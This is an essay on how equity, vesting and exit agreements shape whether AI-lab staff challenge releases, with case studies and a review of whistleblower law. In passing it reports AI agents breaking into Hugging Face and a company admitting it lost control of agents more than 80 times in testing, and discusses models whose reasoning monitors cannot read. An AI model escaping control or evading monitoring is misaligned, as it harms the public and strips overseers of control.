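Suppose an employee has $6 million in vested shares and $4 million in unvested ones, and that delaying a launch would cut the company's value by 5%. The delay would cost her 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. Resigning would cost her $4 million, eight times as much. (Employees' Class E shares at Anthropic carry votes but no claim on profits, so they don't change this calculation.)

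She is also far more certain to lose the $4 million. If she resigns, she forfeits it, but if she argues for a delay, her colleagues may ignore her. One employee among thousands barely affects the share price. Suppose her objection makes a delay one percentage point more likely and also makes it one point more likely that she loses her job. The expected cost of objecting is:

1% × $500,000 + 1% × $4,000,000 = $45,000

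Almost 90% of this cost comes from the risk to her job. On these assumptions, shares give her a much stronger reason to stay and avoid angering her manager than to hurry a launch. She might keep quiet to protect her grant even if she doesn't care when the model comes out.

The share price matters much more to someone who can delay a model on their own. Jared Kaplan, who signs off on Anthropic's releases, has a holding worth roughly $26 billion. His refusal to sign could cause the price to fall 5%, which would cost him about $1.3 billion.

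Even so, large holdings don't reliably predict what leaders will do. Greg Brockman disclosed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, while Sam Altman owns no equity in the company. A 5% fall in OpenAI's value would cost Brockman $1.5 billion and Altman nothing directly. Yet together they defended OpenAI's launch procedures in 2024 and proposed limits on the most capable models in 2026. Altman has other reasons to want the company to succeed, and the two may disagree in private, but if shares alone determined what leaders do, their public positions should have differed more.

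A fall of 5% is also small compared with the ordinary movements of newly listed shares. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and, according to Gulf News, closed 17.1% above the listing price, at about $97. Although no model had been delayed, an employee whose shares were worth $10 million at the opening had lost about 13%, or nearly $1.3 million, by the close.

### After she sells

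Selling vested shares reduces what the employee loses from a delay but not what she loses by resigning. The table uses the same example and ignores tax.

| Situation | Vested shares | Unvested shares | Cost of a 5% fall | Cost of resigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has sold nothing | $6 million | $4 million | $500,000 | $4 million |
| She has sold half her vested shares | $3 million | $4 million | $350,000 | $4 million |
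| She has sold all her vested shares | None | $4 million | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Everything has vested and she has sold nothing | $10 million | None | $500,000 | Nothing |

The last row is rare in practice, because companies often give valued employees new grants before the old ones finish vesting.

The table leaves out how money from a share sale could affect her decision. With $6 million from a sale, she can pay her mortgage whatever happens to the company, so forfeiting $4 million may become bearable. But companies hold sales partly to keep employees. HR Reporter explains that people who own valuable shares they can't sell may become frustrated, and may even owe tax on the shares before they have the cash to pay it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison showing whether employees who sold in October 2025 were more likely to resign or speak out afterwards.

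An employee who plans to sell her shares next month can't wait for the price to recover after a delay, as someone keeping them for years can. She may worry less about a slightly lower price than about the sale falling through. OpenAI's employees had reason to worry about this during the leadership crisis of November 2023, when a share sale was pending.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vesting makes it expensive to leave, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements could also make it expensive to criticise the company afterwards. In May 2024, according to The Hindu, Vox reported that departing employees had to accept confidentiality terms and promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing all their vested equity. In the example, an employee who resigned and refused to sign would have risked $10 million instead of $4 million. Daniel Kokotajlo faced this choice and declined to sign.

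Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company was already fixing its exit paperwork. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or keep them out of share sales. This makes his account harder to accept, though executives do sign long documents they haven't read closely. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

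OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's shares, but the threat could still have had an effect, because the company never has to take shares if everyone signs for fear of losing them. Employees who resign still lose their unvested shares after the change, so the employee in the example could now speak freely after resigning but would still forfeit $4 million.

In December 2025 OpenAI also made it cheaper to leave early by ending the usual one-year wait before any shares vest, as described in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). A new employee with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years now has about $500,000 in vested shares after six months, when previously she would have had none. Walker, whose employer sells share-management software, attributes the change to competition for researchers. OpenAI probably wasn't trying to help dissenters,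 but someone who joins and quickly decides that the company is reckless now has less financial reason to delay leaving.

### Jacob Coxon's departure

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his shares had vested. He had worked there for four months, and the company still required six, he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. His first shares would have vested in early November, about two weeks before the listing.

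Someone interested only in money would have waited, so Coxon's choice is good evidence that he meant what he said, although Mills doesn't report what the shares were worth. He also still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he may still have had a fortune after giving up the shares. That equity might have given him a reason to damage Anthropic, a rival, but Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes him as writing that neither company was "acting responsibly".

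Coxon had helped build models, working on pretraining rather than on a safety team. He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would cut corners under pressure to race. His resignation is better evidence of his beliefs than of a problem with any particular release.

He also had less to lose than colleagues who had joined in 2023 with options at 52 cents. 24 часа reported that Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told CNN that few people had left Anthropic, and that its rising value had deterred employees from leaving because they knew what they would miss. He was describing employees in general, not those worried about safety. People may also stay because they like the work or trust the founders, and a low departure rate doesn't show why they stayed.

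### Giving the money away

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of what they own. Some OpenAI employees who took part in the October 2025 sale have also committed wealth to charity, putting their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to Mint. These are charitable accounts from which a donor can recommend grants but can't take the money back.

A pledge doesn't necessarily make someone care less about the share price. If the employee in the example pledged 80% of her shares, a delay that cost $500,000 would take $100,000 from her and $400,000 from the charities she chose. If she cares as much about the charities as about her own spending, she has as much reason to oppose the delay as before, and she might feel less selfish for opposing it.

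Pledges can also make it harder to resign. She can't donate shares that haven't vested, so leaving would deprive the charities of up to $3.2 million. An employee who thinks this money could save many lives may decide to stay at a company whose releases worry her. Resigning wouldn't affect shares already in a donor-advised fund.

### Do shares make employees careful?

There is a reasonable argument that shares should make staff more cautious, because a disaster could destroy the company and their wealth with it. Whether it works depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a delay costs. Suppose a disaster would wipe out 80% of the company's value, more testing would prevent it, and the delay would again cost 5%. A shareholder who cares only about money should prefer the delay if the chance of disaster is above:

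5% ÷ 80% = 6.25%

If the safety team puts the chance of disaster at 2%, the employee with $10 million in shares would lose an expected $160,000 if the company launches and $500,000 if it waits. She is financially better off if it launches, even though few people would accept a 2% chance of disaster to get a product slightly earlier. If the delay would cut the company's value by only 0.5%, the threshold falls to about 0.6% and she is better off if it waits. Shares therefore encourage caution mainly when a delay would reduce the company's value only slightly.

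The argument also covers only harm that shareholders pay for. A share can't be worth less than nothing, so an employee who owns shares loses no more on them from a disaster that kills a million people than from one that only bankrupts the company. An employee who expects to sell before anyone discovers the harm may lose nothing.

Recent events suggest that even serious warnings don't always hurt employees financially. OpenAI completed its August 2026 sale at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in March, although its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, but two months later Anthropic priced its shares above its planned range. Investors might have paid even more without these events, but employees could reasonably conclude that investors would tolerate a lot of bad news.

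An experiment by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reported in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, gives the argument some support. They asked 211 participants whether they would report fraud, varying whether the participants' stock options would vest soon or much later and whether the options were "in the money", meaning that the strike price was below the market price. When vesting was near, participants were more willing to report if their options were in the money. The paper suggests that people with something to lose want to stop the damage before it grows.

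Half of the participants who held stock options also said they would sell their stock if they discovered fraud and had the chance. Some may have been willing to report it because they expected to sell first, which would be illegal. Anthropic's trading plans should make selling first harder, so they might leave only the better motive. The paper was a draft, and it measured what people said they would do. Its split between near and distant vesting also fits AI companies poorly, because an employee may have some shares vesting next month and others in three years.

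### Research on stock options and reporting

The best-known evidence that shares keep employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied companies whose shareholders had sued them for alleged financial misreporting. It compared these companies with others that faced no such allegation, and with themselves in other years. The sample covered 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

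They measured options granted to ordinary employees as a share of all the company's stock. Posner (2016) gives the averages.

| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary employees |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Companies not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused companies where an employee reported misconduct | 1.37% |
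| Accused companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

The last two figures are the most relevant to AI companies. Among companies accused of misconduct, those where nobody reported it had granted 78% more options than those where someone did. The options employees had already accumulated averaged 6.14% of shares where nobody reported and 3.47% where someone did. Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage reporting by giving employees a financial reason to keep quiet.

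Their data can't show why any particular employee stayed silent, and they acknowledged that the evidence was circumstantial. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, agreed and found some of the evidence puzzling. Fast-growing companies, for example, may grant more options and also be more tempted to exaggerate their profits. Employees at some companies may have said nothing because they didn't know about the misconduct. In a press release quoted by Athens CEO, Rajgopal said that "even a small increase" in stock-based incentives can make reporting less likely, which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

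Another study found that employees with more options may help mislead investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), by Kip Holderness and two colleagues, reports that companies that granted more options to ordinary staff also took more actions that improve short-term results, such as overproducing goods or giving customers overly generous credit. Rushing out a model before the end of a quarter would be a similar decision. The association was weaker in companies with more independent boards and stronger in those with fewer employees, where each person's work affects the share price more. This fits the example of the employee with $10 million, who has thousands of colleagues and so has only a tiny influence on the price.

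The fraud research may not fully apply to AI releases. Misreporting can keep a company's share price high, so an employee who exposes it may cause a large fall. An AI tester who argues for three more weeks of testing has much less effect on the price. Misreporting is also illegal, whereas a launch that a tester considers reckless may be legal. And many AI researchers can find another well-paid job quickly, so they may fear dismissal less than the employees in the study did, although they usually have far more unvested equity to lose.

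The effect of shares may also depend on whether the company is listed. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (Scheetz, 2021) found that people in public companies were more willing to report misconduct when their shares vested further in the future, while people in private companies were less willing. If that result applies to AI companies, Anthropic's newer staff may have become more willing to speak up since November, while OpenAI's still have reason to keep quiet. This prediction is tentative, because the study concerned restricted stock, which its holder can't sell until it vests, and because a listing changes much else about a company.

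Large rewards might offset the pressure to keep quiet. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) describes an experiment in which restricted stock could make managers more likely to report misconduct when large rewards were available, but could hinder reporting when they weren't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays eligible whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. To replace $4 million in unvested shares, the employee in the example would need to expose a violation that led to penalties of about $13 million to $40 million. She might qualify if her company had misled investors about a model's safety, but she would get nothing for reporting a lawful launch that she believed was dangerous.

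## When employees can change a company's decision

A lone employee who objects to a launch risks her unvested shares for a small chance of changing anything. If several hundred colleagues join her, the company can't easily fire them all and may be unable to operate without them. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used this pressure to reverse a decision that only the board had the right to make. Other groups of AI employees have achieved much less, even when executives claimed to agree with them.

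### What makes pressure credible

A petition is easy to sign, so it shows executives how many employees object but not what they would do about it. Refusing to work puts more pressure on a company. Google needed an "air gap", a security feature that keeps sensitive data on physically separate computers, to compete for some military contracts. In 2018, nine of the cloud division engineers it had asked to build the feature refused. They were a tiny part of Google's workforce, but Bloomberg reported that the company then postponed the feature.

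Resigning is a stronger protest, but an employee can do it only once and then loses any say inside the company. A public warning can bring in journalists, customers and lawmakers, who have powers that staff lack. People are more likely to believe a warning from someone who gave something up to make it, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

In the invented dispute, two engineers threatened to resign if the model launched in three weeks. Suppose the delay they want would cost the company $60 million, and losing them would cost $200 million because nobody else could finish their filter. A chief executive who cares only about money should give in if she thinks the chance that they would leave is above:

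$60 million ÷ $200 million = 30%

The engineers' scarce skills account for the $200 million. Their shares vest next month, so the chief executive may think there is only a 10% chance they would leave. A rival's offer to replace those shares could raise that chance to 50%. If 50 colleagues also threatened to leave, the possible loss would be far larger, and punishing the two engineers would be riskier. Support from an owner or a senior executive can instead make a delay acceptable to the people who would otherwise punish the chief executive for it.

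### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and a majority of its directors could dismiss him without anyone else's approval. Investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him: Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening.

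The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. More of its reasons emerged in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders by Elon Musk, an early funder of the company. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the board acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, rather than any single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

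Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns for about a year. Much of the evidence in his 52-page memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had sent the memo to the independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

Altman gave a different account in court, where he called himself honest and trustworthy, blamed "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The trial didn't settle whether the directors had been right to dismiss him, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's turn towards profit. The jury advised the judge to find for Altman, and she dismissed the claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

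The crisis was only partly a fight between safety and commerce. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for OpenAI's next board, concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But a board needs reports it can trust in order to supervise safety, and one of the directors' complaints was that Altman had misled them about which changes to GPT-4 the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved.

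Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive, replacing Murati, who had held the job for two days. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

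On Monday morning, OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and the company reinstated him and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed at first, and eventually 738 of about 770 did, or 96%. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. On Tuesday Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI employees jobs that matched their pay.

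Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman accepted an investigation and didn't regain his board seat until March 2024, so the staff didn't get everything they had demanded.

The directors could legally have refused, but they might then have controlled a company with very few employees. Sutskever later testified that he hadn't expected staff to cheer Altman's dismissal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either. The board weakened its position by giving no examples of Altman's alleged lack of candour, which left employees to weigh the accusation against what they knew of him. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about the allegation and called the dismissal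 "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

### Why almost everyone signed

Money was an obvious reason to sign. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value in early 2023. The sale was unlikely to go ahead at that price if the company collapsed. But employees had to wait two years before selling shares, and OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees at the start of 2023, so most of the 738 signers probably could not take part in the sale. They still had unvested shares to lose.

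Some of the staff were probably very loyal to Altman, but people could sign without trusting him. Murati signed even though she had supplied evidence against him before the dismissal. In testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

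Sutskever told the court that he had signed to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He estimated his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News, so he had a financial reason to save it. But he had owned shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, too. By Monday the company was much less likely to survive, which threatened both his money and his work. His testimony can't show which mattered more to him, though he had once turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI.

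Colleagues also put pressure on one another. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that longtime employees had phoned others late Sunday night to urge them to sign the letter, and that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft. Once most employees had signed, people could easily notice who was missing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, was one of the few who didn't sign. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he thought the directors should resign but objected to details of the letter.

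Fear that the company would collapse best explains why nearly everyone signed, because it applied even to people who disliked Altman or owned no shares. Each new signature also made collapse more likely if the board refused, which gave the next person more reason to sign. The threat to join Microsoft may have been largely a bluff, but the directors couldn't find out without risking the company.

Employees who wanted to stop a dangerous release would lack several of these advantages. Their executives might support the release, and a rival that hired them might well release a similar model. The release would also be a greater threat to people outside the company than to employees' jobs, so colleagues who disagreed with them about the danger would have little reason to join them.

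### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees had few of those advantages in 2018. Google had a contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. In April *The New York Times* reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. More than 4,000 employees later signed the letter, about 5% of the 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. About a dozen employees resigned.

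Executives defended the work at first. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, assured staff that the technology wouldn't fly drones or launch weapons. But on June 1 she told them that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though he added that Google would continue to work with the military in other areas.

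Google gave up little money by yielding to its staff, and some of its leaders were also uneasy about the contract, so this case is only limited evidence that employees can defeat their executives. Gizmodo reported that executives had expected the contract to grow to as much as $250 million a year, about 0.2% of Alphabet's revenue. In a leaked email, Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief AI scientist, warned colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the contract, because the press would seize on it.

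Later protests at Google were less successful. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel's government that it shared with Amazon. The following month, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter calling for an end to military contracts. *Time* reported that they made up about 5% of the laboratory, a share similar to that of the Maven signers, and that Google hadn't given them a meaningful response. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

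Google may have had less reason to fear its staff by then. It had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, so people who lost their jobs faced more competition for new ones. Its rivals were also seeking military work, so an engineer who resigned in protest would have had more trouble than in 2018 finding a large technology company that shared her objections.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their argument that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect people who went public after other methods had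 failed.

The signers made no threats. Most had already left their companies, and the current OpenAI employees among them withheld their names. The signers' main advantage was knowledge, since some had faced OpenAI's threat to cancel critics' shares, which the company had recently had to abandon. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and later that year it published a policy on raising concerns. No leading laboratory seems to have adopted all of the letter's principles. The letter probably had more influence on lawmakers, who began writing protections for AI employees into bills.

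### Pacing the Frontier

The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI employees signed in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, had about 100 times as many signers. They called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who coined the term "pacing", put the number of signers at 1,386 in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. She guessed that this was 8–10% of employees at frontier laboratories, which would mean the laboratories employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people in total.

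The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed pacing in September. The letter's signers may have persuaded them, but Coxon's resignation had already attracted enormous attention, and both companies had legal and commercial reasons to look careful. The signers had also directed their main request at governments, so an executive could agree with them and still launch the next model on schedule while waiting for a rule that bound every rival. By early December the letter had contributed to pledges and proposals, but no government appears to have imposed a slower pace.

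Private warnings about a specific risk also failed at OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a congressional letter that cites a *New York Times* report. According to the report, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's explanation that it had underestimated the model therefore looks incomplete, since employees had apparently told executives about the poor monitoring.

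### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. All three had publicly criticised the industry and had recently been pressing OpenAI to be more open. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read.

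Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers read it for signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but harder to check. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and colleagues had written a similar one by August. On September 1 the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began investigating who had leaked this.

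According to the *Wall Street Journal* account carried by Hindustan Times, security staff then called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

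OpenAI says the three fired researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

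The researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters. Korbak said OpenAI told him only that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. In their open letter, the three wrote that they had talked to outsiders in coordination with "board members and the C-suite", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

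Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to in her conduct.

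Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or private employment records, and it denies that the Signal messages were the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they can protect an honest critic as easily as a leaker. Sutskever had sent his memo about Altman to directors in much the same way. The three may also have broken a rule and been treated more harshly because they were outspoken. To test that, an investigator would need to compare their treatment with that of other staff who used Signal to discuss work with outsiders.

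The dismissals may discourage employees from raising concerns even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI had also dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he disputed the allegation, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Careful employees who know about both cases may stop talking even to outsiders they are allowed to talk to.

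OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing precise rules about which outside experts staff may contact, and how. The researchers asked for such rules in their letter. They also asked OpenAI to keep its promises on outside auditors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI replied that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13, including what the three had shared and with whom. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, but the dismissed researchers called the terms a retreat from Altman's earlier pledge, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. By early December OpenAI hadn't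 publicly explained the alleged breach in any detail, and there was no sign that it would rehire any of the three.

### Do staff need executives on their side?

| Case | Demand | Share of staff | Threat | Executives' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and never build warfare technology | About 5% of Alphabet | Some resignations, but no joint threat | Defended the contract at first | Google let the contract end but kept other military work |
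| OpenAI crisis, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | About 96% | Move to Microsoft | Mostly supported the staff | Altman returned and three directors left |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Protect people who warn about risks | Well under 1% | Publicity | OpenAI agreed on the need for debate | No full adoption by companies, some interest from lawmakers |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Slow AI development internationally | 8–10% of frontier staff, by a signer's guess | None | Altman and Amodei later endorsed pacing | Pledges and proposals, but no agreed slowdown |
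| Dismissed researchers, 2026 | Keep models monitorable, admit auditors and allow open discussion | Three people | Publicity | Agreed with the requests but defended the dismissals | Limited agreements with assessors, and no reinstatement |

The staff's biggest victory came when most executives supported them. But executives also claimed to agree with the pacing letter and with the three researchers' requests, and staff gained far less in those cases. In the Maven dispute, employees won something even though their executives opposed them. Executive support therefore seems to be neither necessary nor enough, although five well-known cases can't establish a general rule. Many smaller disputes, including some that staff won quietly, probably never became public.

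How much a company would lose by giving in explains these results better. Google lost little by ending Maven, while keeping it would have meant months of bad publicity and more resignations. OpenAI's directors could reinstate Altman or risk losing nearly all their staff. An AI company would lose much more by slowing development than Google did by ending Maven, and the signers of the pacing letter hadn't threatened to leave if executives did nothing. Executives still matter because they estimate the losses from giving in and from refusing, and can make a concession look minor or ruinous to the board.

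Haydn Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by AI researchers and employees. It attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to bargaining power, which came from high demand for a small supply of skilled people. Both may now be weaker. Anthropic has thousands of employees who joined recently, and they are less likely to share one culture than a few hundred colleagues who know one another. If AI systems take over more of the research, companies will also find it easier to replace researchers. But 1,386 signatures across rival companies suggest that some of the shared culture has survived.

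*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, divides the reporting of a harm into three steps: someone identifies it, someone with authority decides whether it matters, and the company responds. Workers claim a say in the decision because the system affects them, they helped make it, or they know it closely. The Maven signers mainly claimed a say over what they made. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring knew the tests closely. They identified the harm, but their warning failed at the second step, when executives decided that speed mattered more.

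A formal role in that second step would make staff rely less on threats. The venture capitalist writing for Brookings suggested that employees could elect a representative to the board, or form a council that executives must consult, as some workers in other countries do. An elected director might have warned OpenAI's board in 2023 that staff would revolt. But she would have one vote among several, and employees who own shares might elect someone who promised to protect the share price.

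### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act's threshold for a catastrophic risk is roughly the same as the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, so the law can protect an employee who warns about a lawful launch.

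Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must tell the employee each month what they are doing about the report, and inform directors and officers of such reports at least quarterly. This gives a tester a way to reach the board without relying on her manager.

The protection depends heavily on who reports the danger and to whom.

| Person and action | Does SB 53 protect it? |
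|---|---|
| A safety tester reports a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| She reports it to her manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| She tells a journalist or an outside evaluator | No |
| A product manager with no responsibility for these risks reports it to the attorney general | No |
| A contractor who rates the model's answers reports it | No |

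An older California law might protect the product manager if she reasonably believed the company was acting illegally, but the tester who talks to a journalist may have no protection. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but companies keep much of that control.

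SB 53 may well cover the three dismissed researchers, because they worked on safety. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and a court might treat that as a protected report if he had described a specific catastrophic danger. His conversations with Greenblatt would not count. If any of the three sued under the law and showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. It would then have to show a court at least some of the evidence it has kept private.

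Other laws protect employees better when they raise financial matters than when they warn of danger. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used illegally restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements (Portland Press Herald, 2024). The next month, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman with concerns that the agreements might stop staff from making protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024). Federal rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the commission, but those reports have to concern possible violations of securities law. Anthropic's employees gained further protection against retaliation when the company listed its shares in November, but mainly for reporting fraud. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but generally not those who protest about what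 their company sells.

Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect people who report AI dangers to federal authorities or inside their companies. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but may not protect those who report a danger that breaks no rule.

Public warnings can still lead to legal action that employees couldn't bring themselves. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court could order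 the company to change how it tests models, which a petition can't do. But the suit came four months after the attack. An employee who reports a danger two weeks before a launch needs a faster response, and SB 53 doesn't require the company to delay the launch while anyone investigates her report.
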